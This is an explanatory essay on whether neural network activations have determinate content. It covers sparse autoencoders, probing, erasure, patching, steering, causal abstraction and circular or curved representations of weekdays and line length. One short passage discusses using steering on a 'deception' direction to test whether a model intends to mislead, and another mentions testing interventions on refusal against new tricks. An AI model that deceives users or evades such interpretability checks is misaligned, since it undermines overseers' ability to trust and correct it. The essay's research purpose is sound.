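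The activity that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct is not just random noise. Engels and others could partly predict it with a linear function of the original activations, and could predict its size even better. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same passages as smaller ones. Some of the missing activity may be rare features that the dictionary has not learned, and some may be activity that is nearly always present, which the sparsity penalty discourages the dictionary from representing.

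The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct also affects behaviour. Marks and others used about 100 latents, with the reconstruction errors as separate items, to explain how a small language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they removed the errors from the main channel that carries information between layers, the model performed much worse. A team at Anthropic used 10 million transcoder latents to trace computations in an 18-layer model, and 39% of the influence they measured still passed through the errors. Even if a latent represents French, the errors may contain information about French that the latent misses.

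The variance a direction explains can also be a poor guide to its importance. Braun and others found that an ordinary autoencoder used a cluster of 593 latents for a single high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction barely changed the model's output after the first word. Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used only two latents for it.

### Different sizes and different starting points

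If a network has a unique list of features, a small dictionary might find some of them and a large one might find more, but any feature they both found would have the same latent in each. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

In one experiment, researchers added latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. Some latents were close to ones the small dictionary already had. Others were new, and adding all of the new ones reduced the reconstruction error by about 10%. So the small dictionary was incomplete, as we would expect if larger dictionaries just find more features from the same list.

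The second test is harder to reconcile with that view. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary for GPT-2. It explained about 55% of their variance, using about four latents per direction. For example, the direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Likewise, in the example with shapes and colours, a second autoencoder could rebuild all six combinations from five latents, one for each of the two shapes and three colours.

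These results cast doubt on the idea that the latents in a large dictionary are basic units, but they don't rule out basic units. "Scientist" and "Germany" might be the model's real features, and "Einstein" a side effect of the penalty. The second autoencoder decomposed only the directions in the dictionary, and left 45% of their variance unexplained. Leask and colleagues did not test whether the model itself builds "Einstein" from the smaller parts. The model might well use both a feature for Einstein and features for scientists.

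The latents an autoencoder learns can also depend on its random starting weights. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different starting weights and found that 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This is good agreement, but it need not hold for other designs. When Braun and others trained autoencoders only to preserve the model's output, different starting weights produced different latents.

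Gerasimov and others (2026) examined which latents reappear across training runs. The stable ones accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting the next word. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare details of wording and had little effect individually, but together they tended to fall within the same low-dimensional region of activation space in every run. This could happen if, for example, activations spread out evenly in every direction within a plane. Any pair of perpendicular axes would then describe them equally well, so each run could find a different pair even though every run finds the same plane.

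In that case, the plane would be a better candidate for the vehicle than either axis. A label for either axis would describe a particular training run, and nothing in the activations would make it right or wrong. This is the best evidence so far that some questions about a latent's content have no unique answer, but it applies to the unstable latents, which seem to matter least. Agreement between runs shows that the stable latents do not depend on chance, but it does not show that they are correct, since every run has the same penalty and could produce the same six latents where the network has five features.

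The opposite problem is merging. If a dictionary is too small, it can reduce its error by giving a single latent to two features that often occur together, which Chanin and others call hedging. In artificial data with separate features, this is a mistake. But trained networks also give overlapping directions to things that occur together. Networks that Prieto and colleagues trained did this with "December" and "Christmas". Shi and colleagues point out that a merged latent might then describe the network correctly, even if it doesn't match a person's list of separate concepts.

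Dictionaries with five and six latents can fit the same activations equally well. To find out whether a network treats red as one thing or as part of three different combinations, researchers have to change the activations and see how the later layers respond. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Bringing a magnet close reveals the difference, but looking at the filings or weighing them does not.

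## How can one test whether the network uses a feature as what it is said to mean?

The usual test is to change the feature's activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the proposed meaning predicts. Reading information from the feature is not enough, because a layer can contain information that the rest of the network never uses. *Use and usability* (2026) similarly argues that information in one brain area, however convenient its format, may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it, because it then has no role in behaviour.

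### A network that draws animals

Suppose a network of sixty layers draws whatever animal a user asks for. The first thirty layers summarise the request in fifty numbers for properties such as size, furriness and tail length. The last thirty use these numbers to draw the animal. If researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the second half, using requests for hundreds of animals, it would probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". A larger dictionary might add one for "fat giraffe".

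These labels would accurately describe when each latent was active, but the drawing layers have no separate step for giraffes. They apply the same geometry to size, furriness and the other variables for every animal. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained no unicorns and the first thirty layers could not produce those numbers.

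A defender of sparse dictionaries could reply that this network is unusual because it does only one thing, while a language model does many things but only a few at once. A dictionary with a limited number of latents might then do better to give each of the fifty variables a latent than to use a thousand latents on animals. This makes the problem less likely in a language model, but it doesn't show which latents are free of it.

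Changing the activations may not reveal the mistake either. If we replace the activations with those that the giraffe latent stands for, all fifty numbers take the values for a giraffe, and the network draws one. Shortening only the neck slightly is more informative. If the drawing layers use the variables separately, the network draws a giraffe with a slightly shorter neck. If they first recognise a giraffe and then draw a stored picture of one, the drawing stays the same. A useful test needs a case where the rival accounts predict different drawings.

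### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding regards these as building blocks that most philosophers of cognitive science accept, and leaves open how a full theory would fix content. Her main contribution is to describe an experiment for testing each condition.

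Suppose that BERT has been trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that it wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test for information, we train a probe to predict parts of speech from the activations and check it on new sentences. To test for use, we change the activations so that probes become less certain about the part of speech but their other predictions stay roughly the same. BERT's judgements should then become less accurate. To test for misrepresentation, we change the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the researcher is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

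The probes stand in for the later layers, since we don't know how those layers extract the information. Harding therefore wants the tests to hold for every probe that plausibly resembles what the later layers do. She suggests restricting the set to linear probes that are no larger than necessary, though she allows exceptions. In practice, one can train only a sample of the probes in the set.

The output also has to get worse in the way the feature's supposed meaning predicts. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If we remove information about whether the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its predictions may be worse, but they still reflect a singular subject, so we have probably disturbed its information about tense.

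*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, and also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the condition redundant for its own purposes. The condition matters more for determinate content, because the disjunction problem arises from the difficulty of saying when a state is wrong. The test can expose an error only after the researcher has chosen which property the state is supposed to represent.

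### Erasing one property and damaging another

A common method for testing use is iterative null space projection. Researchers train a linear probe for a property and remove from the activations everything the probe reads. They then train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. If the network then performs worse, it seems to have been using the property.

Harding argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the method may also have removed information about other properties. For example, suppose every image shows one of three colours, and a layer with two units represents red as (1, 0), green as (−0.5, 0.87) and blue as (−0.5, −0.87). A linear probe for red needs only the first activation, so the method sets that activation to zero. The table shows the effect on a probe for green that was trained before the erasure and should give 1 for green and 0 for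 the other colours.

| Colour shown | Original activations | Green probe | Activations after erasing red | Green probe after erasing red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.33 |
| green | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | (0, 0.87) | 0.83 |
| blue | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | (0, −0.87) | −0.17 |

If a later unit detects green only when this reading is above 0.9, erasing red stops the unit from detecting green. A researcher who saw performance fall might conclude that the network had been using information about red, even if no later unit did. Harding points out that some overlap of this kind is guaranteed when a layer carries more properties than it has dimensions. The method is therefore least reliable in layers with superposition.

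The erasure test can also miss a property that the network uses. After the erasure, red lies midway between green and blue, so no linear probe can pick it out. But red is the only colour that leaves both activations at zero, so a few ReLU units in the next layer could still detect it perfectly. In the experiments that introduced the method, a non-linear probe could likewise still recover the erased property.

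Harding suggests changing the activations in small steps instead, with a penalty for any change in what the probes for other properties predict. This requires a list of the other properties, some of which may be unfamiliar to people. She adds that sometimes the information about one property cannot be changed without affecting the information about another, because the two went together in the training data. In such cases it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent. This seems right if the network treats the two properties alike. But a failure to separate them could also mean that researchers have not found the right intervention, since correlated properties can have different vehicles.

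### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers mostly use three kinds of intervention. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by setting a unit to zero. In patching, they replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations, or fix a latent at a chosen value, then see how the model's output changes.

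The invented layer that represents a car as (1, 0), a fish as (0, 1) and a cat as (1, 1) illustrates the first two. Setting unit 1 to zero on an image of a car leaves (0, 0), and the network detects nothing. On an image of a cat it leaves (0, 1), and the network detects a fish. The network therefore uses unit 1 to detect both cats and cars, which rules out the suggestion that the unit means "cat" and that its response to cars is an accident the network doesn't use.

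If we patch the activation of unit 1 from an image of a car into an image of a fish, the pair becomes (1, 1) and the network detects a cat. An activation from a cat image would have had the same effect, so the later units can't respond to whether a cat or a car caused it. This result can't settle whether unit 1 means "cat or car" or is only part of a representational vehicle, because both accounts predict it.

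Patching has a further limit as a way to detect errors because, as Harding points out, it takes an activation from another input and assumes that the network represented that input correctly. The two inputs must also differ only in the property under test, which is easy to arrange for "he" and "she" but not for most properties.

In the best-known example of steering, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When they fixed the latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The effect was specific enough to make a broader label such as "bridges" or "landmarks" unlikely. But the model never produces such a high value by itself, and its later layers may respond differently to the latent's ordinary activity.

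Harding raises the same concern about interventions in general. An activation vector far outside its usual range can produce strange behaviour, especially if many layers follow. Other parts of the network can also compensate for the change and hide its effect. She suggests judging an intervention by how it changes the predictions of each later layer, instead of by the final output.

Later work found steering less dependable than the bridge example suggests. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and others as a case where a linear probe predicted a property accurately, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. They also cite evidence that entanglement between features limits what intervening on one of them can achieve. Unreliable steering is hard to interpret because the model might not use the direction, or might use it only together with others.

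Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to explain what each kind of evidence supports. If activations in a layer predict refusals, we can say refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer represents it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we can say the change has this effect on prompts like those tested, but not that we have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new ways of tricking the model. Claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt need even stronger evidence.

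### A pathway that is normally idle

An intervention can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can change a model's output as if a feature had changed, even though the effect comes from a "dormant parallel pathway" that is normally inactive.

Suppose a network has three units, A, B and C, and should output x, which is 0 or 1. Its output is 2B + C. Unit A equals x, but nothing later uses it. Unit B is always 0, though changing it would change the output. Unit C also equals x, and it produces the correct output.

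| Change made to an input with x = 0, using activations from an input with x = 1 | A, B, C | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| patch A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| patch B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| patch C | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| patch the direction halfway between A and B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |

Patching A or B alone has no effect, but patching the direction halfway between them changes the output completely. The direction contains information about x because it includes A, and it affects the output because it includes B, which the patch moves to a value it never has in normal operation. Unit C, which the network actually uses, stays at 0 throughout.

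Makelov and colleagues did not reject patching directions, but they asked for more evidence that the model relies on the direction. In the example, patching A and B together instead of the single direction gives (1, 0, 0) and an output of 0. Wu and others replied that an explanation found by patching a single direction is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output. But if content depends on what later layers do with a state, or did with it during training, the direction between A and B represents nothing, because B never contributed to a success.

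### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers often state their hypothesis as an algorithm with named variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each variable can be matched to a part of the network so that changing either one has the same effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates this to the conditions of information, use and misrepresentation. Its example is a small network that takes two pairs of items and checks whether the answer to "are these the same?" is the same for both pairs. If the items are faces, one part of the network might represent that the second pair show the same expression. That part carries the information, the network uses it to produce its answer, and if it represents two different expressions as the same, this can explain a wrong answer.

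To test whether part of a network matches a variable in an algorithm, researchers swap that part's activations between two inputs and measure how often the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. This rate is called the interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 1 seems like strong evidence that the part has the variable's content, though more than one algorithm can score 1 for the same network.

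Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute an exclusive-or, then searched exhaustively for explanations. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the whole task by themselves. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They also tested two complete algorithms for the task and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

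Most of these explanations are incompatible. Some place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and others assign different contents to the same units. For example, the exclusive-or of A and B can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". A unit that signals "A or B" in the first algorithm might have to signal "A without B" in the second.

Some of the rival interpretations come from how the search turned activations into gates. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 for A alone, 2 for B alone and 3 for both. If we count anything above 0 as "on", the unit computes "A or B". With the cut-off above 1, it detects B, and above 2, it computes "A and B". If the next layer uses the exact activation, the network itself applies none of these cut-offs, and it may be better to conclude that the unit has one graded content than three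 rival ones.

As hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training on more logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number significantly. This gives some reason to hope that a large model with many tasks would leave less room for rival explanations. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

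### When the map does the work

The methods above usually match each variable of the algorithm to a unit or a direction. Since networks can also encode variables non-linearly, one might allow any reversible function to translate a layer's activations into variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, if any such function is allowed, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network under fairly weak assumptions.

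The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that for each output, some activations produce it. A sufficiently complicated function can then work out the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables, and choose activations that make the later layers give the output the algorithm predicts. The function does the computation, and the network only encodes the input and turns the chosen activations into the output.

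The experiments confirmed this. On the pair-comparison task, non-linear maps reached an interchange accuracy above 80% on networks with random weights. On the Mary and John sentence-completion task, they reached 100% on randomly initialised language models. They also succeeded on the smallest trained models tested, which can't do the task. A perfect score in these cases does not show that the network represents who gave the book to whom.

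Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumes the network encodes information linearly, which is part of what we want to find out. A linear map may miss a property that is encoded non-linearly, such as red after the erasure in the earlier example, which a few ReLU units could still detect. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complicated a map should be.

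Harding's idea of matching probes to the later layers suggests a partial answer. If the next layer computes weighted sums and ReLUs, a map that does much more than this can find variables that the next layer could not use. This doesn't give an exact limit, because several layers together can compute more than a single layer can. The experiments also suggest comparing the maps needed at different points in training. As a language model trained, the map needed to match the algorithm perfectly became simpler, as we would expect if training gradually made the variables available to the network itself.

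### What the tests can rule out

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims, which help show how much each result establishes. A claim at one level does not always require all the claims below it. For example, a later layer can use a feature even if no one can recover its exact value. The tests above correspond to the levels roughly as follows.

| Result | Level of claim it supports | What could still be wrong |
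|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the property | 1 (encoded) or 2 (accurately recoverable) | later layers may ignore it |
| Erasing the property makes the output worse | towards 5 (a cause of behaviour) | the erasure may have damaged another property |
| Steering or patching changes the output as the label predicts | towards 5 | the effect may come through an idle pathway, or only at extreme values |
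| One algorithm passes every interchange test | 5, if the match is linear and the pathway is normal | an incompatible algorithm may pass too |
| An algorithm fits only through an unrestricted map | 1 or 2 | the map may do the computation |
| The account predicts the effects of new changes | 6 (explains the computation) | rivals may make the same predictions |

The drawing network shows why the sixth level matters. An account based on giraffes and an account based on fifty variables both predict what happens when we install the activations for a giraffe, but only the second predicts the short-necked giraffe and the unicorn. Shi and colleagues ask that an account also succeed on cases like these, which researchers did not use to build it.

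Interventions can therefore rule out a proposed content if it predicts the wrong effects. For example, the direction labelled "deception" is active both when a model lies and when it writes about a swindler. If the direction represents an intention to mislead, increasing its activity while the model answers a chemistry question should make the answer false. If it represents deceit as a topic, the answer should stay correct but might mention fraud. The direction's activity on ordinary text may not distinguish the two contents, but this intervention probably would.

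Interventions are less helpful when two possible contents would give a state the same effects inside the network. The unit in InceptionV1 that responds to dog fur, and once responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture, might represent fur or only the texture. On either reading, raising its activity should make the label "dog" more likely. Harding's test for misrepresentation doesn't settle the question, because lowering the unit's activity on the spoon photograph would presumably help the network give the right label in both cases. If the unit represents fur, this corrects an error. If it represents texture, its activity was already correct, and texture was only a poor guide to the label in this photograph. To choose between the two readings, we would have to add a principle such as Shea's, that a state's content is whatever explains the network's success at its task.

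## Can the arrangement of many activations carry content that no single direction carries?

Many activations together can carry content that no single direction carries if the network uses the relations among them. On a map of Italy, one dot represents Rome, another Naples and a third Milan. The distances between the dots also represent that Rome is closer to Naples than to Milan, which no single mark represents. Philosophers call this structural representation, in which relations among vehicles represent relations among the things those vehicles stand for. According to Artiga (2026), they became interested in it partly because critics had argued that science could explain the mind without representations. Defenders of representations hoped that structural representation would provide cases that are hard to explain in any other way.

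Robert Cummins proposed in 1996 that a representation's content depends on its structure, while the way a system uses it determines its target. If someone uses a map of Oslo to get around Bergen, the map still represents Oslo, and the mistake is the mismatch with the target. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) applied the idea of structural resemblance to brains. On their account, a pattern of relations resembles the world, so activations for similar colours can lie close together without being coloured. They added that the system has to interpret the structure. For Shea, a relation among vehicles has content only if the system exploits it to perform its task.

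### Why a match in structure is not enough

Matches in structure are easy to find. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, imagines assigning a height of 12 cm to 0 °C, 44 cm to 1 °C and 5 cm to 2 °C. The heights seem to be in no order, but we can define a relation that puts 12 before 44 and 44 before 5, which preserves the order of the temperatures. If we allow any relation, any seven things match any other seven in structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, concludes that a theory relying on such matches alone would count every structure as a representation and give it radically indeterminate content.

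Williams therefore follows Shea in requiring that the system exploit the match, and divides this into two conditions. First, the system's processing has to respond to the relation. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and the order of their shades might match some order in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades. Second, the match has to help explain the system's success. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help explain how it catches flies.

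Place cells are the standard example of a brain using a match between its internal links and the layout of the world. Cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other and fire together. In several models of route planning, a rat's brain uses these links to find the shortest route to a goal while the rat isn't moving through those places. If cell A is strongly linked to B, and B to C, activity can pass from A to C through B, and the rat can take that route. If the links didn't match the layout of the maze, the rat would plan routes that are blocked by walls. The links between cells therefore represent which places are adjacent, which no single cell represents.

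Each cell still gets its own place from where the rat is when the cell fires, so the links add content to cells that already have some. (Maley describes nearby place cells as standing for nearby places, but recordings have generally found no such order in the tissue. The relation that matters in these models is which cells fire together.)

The order of cells in the primary visual cortex is much easier to see, since neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. But Maley reports Artiga's argument that this layout might be a by-product of development, perhaps arising because it saves energy, and might play no part in later processing. In that case the layout would represent nothing, even if it maps the visual field well.

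### Seven days on a circle

The best-known example in a language model is a circle of weekdays. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle of the seven days in calendar order, and those from another formed a similar circle of the months. In GPT-2, a third group produced a circle of the years of the twentieth century.

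Suppose the circle has radius 1, Monday is at the top and the other days follow at equal steps of 51.4 degrees. The table shows each day's reading along the direction from the centre to Monday and along the direction at right angles to it.

| Day | Angle | Along Monday's direction | At right angles to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
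| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

If the seven days of the week are represented as evenly spaced points on a unit circle, the reading along Monday's direction is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. But a unit that responds only when this reading is above 0.7 detects only Monday, and six similar units could detect the other days. So each day can have its own direction, even though all seven share two dimensions. None of these directions alone carries the fact that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

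A toy network stored five properties at the corners of a pentagon. The properties occurred independently, so neighbours on the pentagon had no tendency to occur together. A regular polygon may reflect an order among the things it represents or only a way of packing them into a small space, and its shape does not show which.

Engels and colleagues test statistically whether a shape is one feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation divides it into parts that vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds. The circles were fairly irreducible by this test. Out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score. This is evidence that the two dimensions belong together, but the test measures only how the activations are distributed, so it doesn't show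 what the network does with them.

To study whether the models use the circles, the researchers gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B, a model of about the same size, got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give. The researchers then replaced the point on the circle for the day in the question with the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation vector at that word to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did.

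Later layers of these models read from the circle which day the question mentions, but they may not use the order of the days on it. Seven points scattered over the plane in any order would pass the same test if the later layers had learned which point stood for which day. A network that used the order could add two days to any starting day by rotating its point 102.9 degrees. A network that didn't could convert the day to a number, add two and convert the result back. Feucht and others reported in 2026 that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition, so the circle might only identify the day and play no part in the arithmetic.

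### Which point is Tuesday?

Suppose, though, that a network does use which points are neighbours. This still doesn't settle which point represents which day.

| What we know about the seven points | Possible matches to the days |
|---|---|
| each point stands for a different day | 5,040 |
| neighbouring points stand for consecutive days | 14 |
| also, one particular point stands for Tuesday | 2 |
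| also, one of its neighbours stands for Wednesday | 1 |

There are 14 matches because Monday could be at any of the seven points, and the days could run in either direction from there. Calling one direction "clockwise" doesn't help, because the same circle seen from behind runs the other way. If the network has an operation that moves every point one step round, and we know that it means "one day later", then seven matches remain. But we can't tell from the circle alone whether it means "later" or "earlier".

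The circle also doesn't show that the points represent days. The seven notes of a musical scale form a cycle too, and so do the seven colours that Newton arranged in a circle. A theory like Cummins's, which takes content from structure alone, seems to imply that the circle represents all of these equally well. Maley reports that Nirshberg and Shapiro raised this objection in 2020 against the idea that structural representations have more definite content than simple detectors. Maley accepts the objection and thinks we usually need criteria independent of structure to determine what something represents. A thermometer, for example, represents temperature because of how people designed it and use it.

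In a language model, links to inputs and outputs can determine which activation point stands for which day. The word "Tuesday" puts the activation at one point and "Wednesday" puts it at another, which leaves only one way to match the points to the days. The outputs provide a check, since a model with its activation at the Tuesday point should continue "One day from that is" with "Wednesday". Once we know the points for all seven words, we no longer need the arrangement to tell which point stands for which day.

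The arrangement can then represent relations among the days, if the network uses those relations. It can also give content to points that have no link of their own, much as a traveller who recognises two towns on an unlabelled map can work out what the other dots stand for. For example, a position between two known points on a curve might represent an intermediate value, even if no word had ever produced an activation there.

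### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the points between days on the circle have such content. In Mistral 7B, activations for "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday, and those for "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. This suggested the circle might represent time continuously.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32 and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. This curve is a manifold, which in this literature means a curved line or surface in activation space along which activations vary with some quantity. They then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps,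 either along the curve or in a straight line.

A straight line from Tuesday to Friday cuts across the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the line's midpoint is 0.22 from the centre, and no day's activations lie there. Along such lines, the model's probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Along the curve, the most probable answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday in order. This is partly to be expected, because the curve goes through the average activations for those two days.

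Comparing distances is more informative. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday, so its outputs also form a circle. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along this output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. The curve therefore describes changes in the model's answers better than straight lines do, at least near the end of the network.

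Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, retested the weekday circle and concluded that it is seven separate states in a ring. They steered the same model at layer 2 instead of layer 28, which is close to the output, where activations translate fairly directly into probabilities for words. At layer 2, equal steps around the curve had very unequal effects, with the output hardly changing near each day and changing rapidly in between.

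They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days on the circle. Times of day shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed it by between one and two hours. The model seems to represent the time of day, but not by position on the circle.

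Sentences that were uncertain about the day did not fill the gaps between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved closer to the centre as the sentence became less definite. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the surrounding text moved all seven days' activations together and left the gaps between them largely empty.

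The point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday therefore seems to have no content. Hardly any input produces it, and it does not make the model treat the time as midnight. On theories like Millikan's and Shea's, a state that never contributed to a success doesn't represent anything. The curve between the days comes from how the researchers joined the averages. Gupta and colleagues are more cautious about the evidence from steering, because the model's scores for the weekday words account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern. They also note that days are discrete, so a continuous quantity could behave differently.

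### A curve for counting characters

The number of characters in a line of text can take many values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track the length of the current line, work out the maximum width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers broke ordinary prose into lines of at most 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters, then averaged the layer 2 activations for each line position from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among them.

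A single direction also carries a lot of information about the count, since a linear decoder trained on the activations explained 98.5% of the count's variance. But neighbouring counts on a straight line lie very close together and are hard to tell apart, and giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions separates neighbouring counts better than a line does and uses far fewer dimensions than separate directions would.

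In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose that the cosine similarity between activations can encode distances between values through the shortest path along such a curve. Suppose every activation vector has length 1 and the vectors for successive counts have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Neighbours are then 0.2 apart, so 50 steps along the curve cover a distance of 10 and 100 steps cover 20. No two points can be more than 2 apart in a straight line, so straight-line distance is a poor measure of how far apart two distant counts are. They tested the theory on the activations of language models, and it would help to explain why Wurgaft and colleagues got better results with distances along the curve.

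Interventions suggest that the model uses the curve. Erasing the curve's dimensions from one early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where a line break came next. In a passage whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average activation for 42 in three early layers with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The next step in the computation uses the arrangement. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare activation vectors from different places in the text, multiply the vectors by learned weights and take a dot product. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that turn the curve for the current count to line up, at an offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The dot product is large when the difference between the count and the line width falls within a certain range.

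In a simplified version with two circles, a count of c is at an angle of 2c degrees on one circle, and a width of w is at 2w degrees on the other. A head turns the first circle by 10 degrees and compares the two points.

| Line width | Characters so far | Characters left | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 1 |
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 1 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.64 |

The head responds most strongly when 5 characters are left, whatever the width. It barely distinguishes 5 characters from 10. The real model separates nearby counts better because its curves bend through more dimensions, and it combines several heads with different offsets. One rotation works for every width only because both curves put the numbers in the same order. If the points were scattered, the head would need to learn each combination of count and width separately.

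The relation between these two activations therefore carries content that neither has alone. One represents the line's current length and the other its maximum length, and their relative position represents how much room is left. The model's processing responds to that relation, and its match with real line lengths helps explain why the model breaks lines in the right places. These are Williams's two conditions, and the evidence for them is much stronger here than for the weekday circle.

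### What a sparse dictionary does to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the counting mechanism through the 10 million latents of a dictionary, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these latents were active at particular positions in a line. One, for example, responded to counts between about 35 and 55, and another to counts between about 45 and 65. The ranges became wider at higher counts, and at most positions, two latents were active. The researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten latents alone and got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks.

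The sparsity penalty grows with the total activity of the latents, which explains why a dictionary covers a curve with many local latents. Suppose that activations lie around a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right could rebuild every point, but a point halfway between up and right would need a total activity of 1.41, as in the turned drawing. With ten latents spaced evenly around the circle, a point halfway between two neighbouring latents needs both at 0.53, for a total of 1.05, and a point on a latent's own direction needs only 1. Engels and colleagues rely on this effect when they look for circles by grouping latents with similar directions.

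It is less clear whether each local latent has a content of its own. The latent for counts from 35 to 55 resembles a unit in Hinton's coarse coding, whose content is unspecific but determinate, something like "between 35 and 55 characters so far". But it also resembles a square in a map's grid, which covers a definite area but has edges that don't follow anything on the ground, and a finer grid would describe the same country. The attention heads rotate the whole curve, so the edges of a latent's range don't seem to affect what they do. If so, the latent marks a place on the curve, and the network has no separate state for "between 35 and 55".

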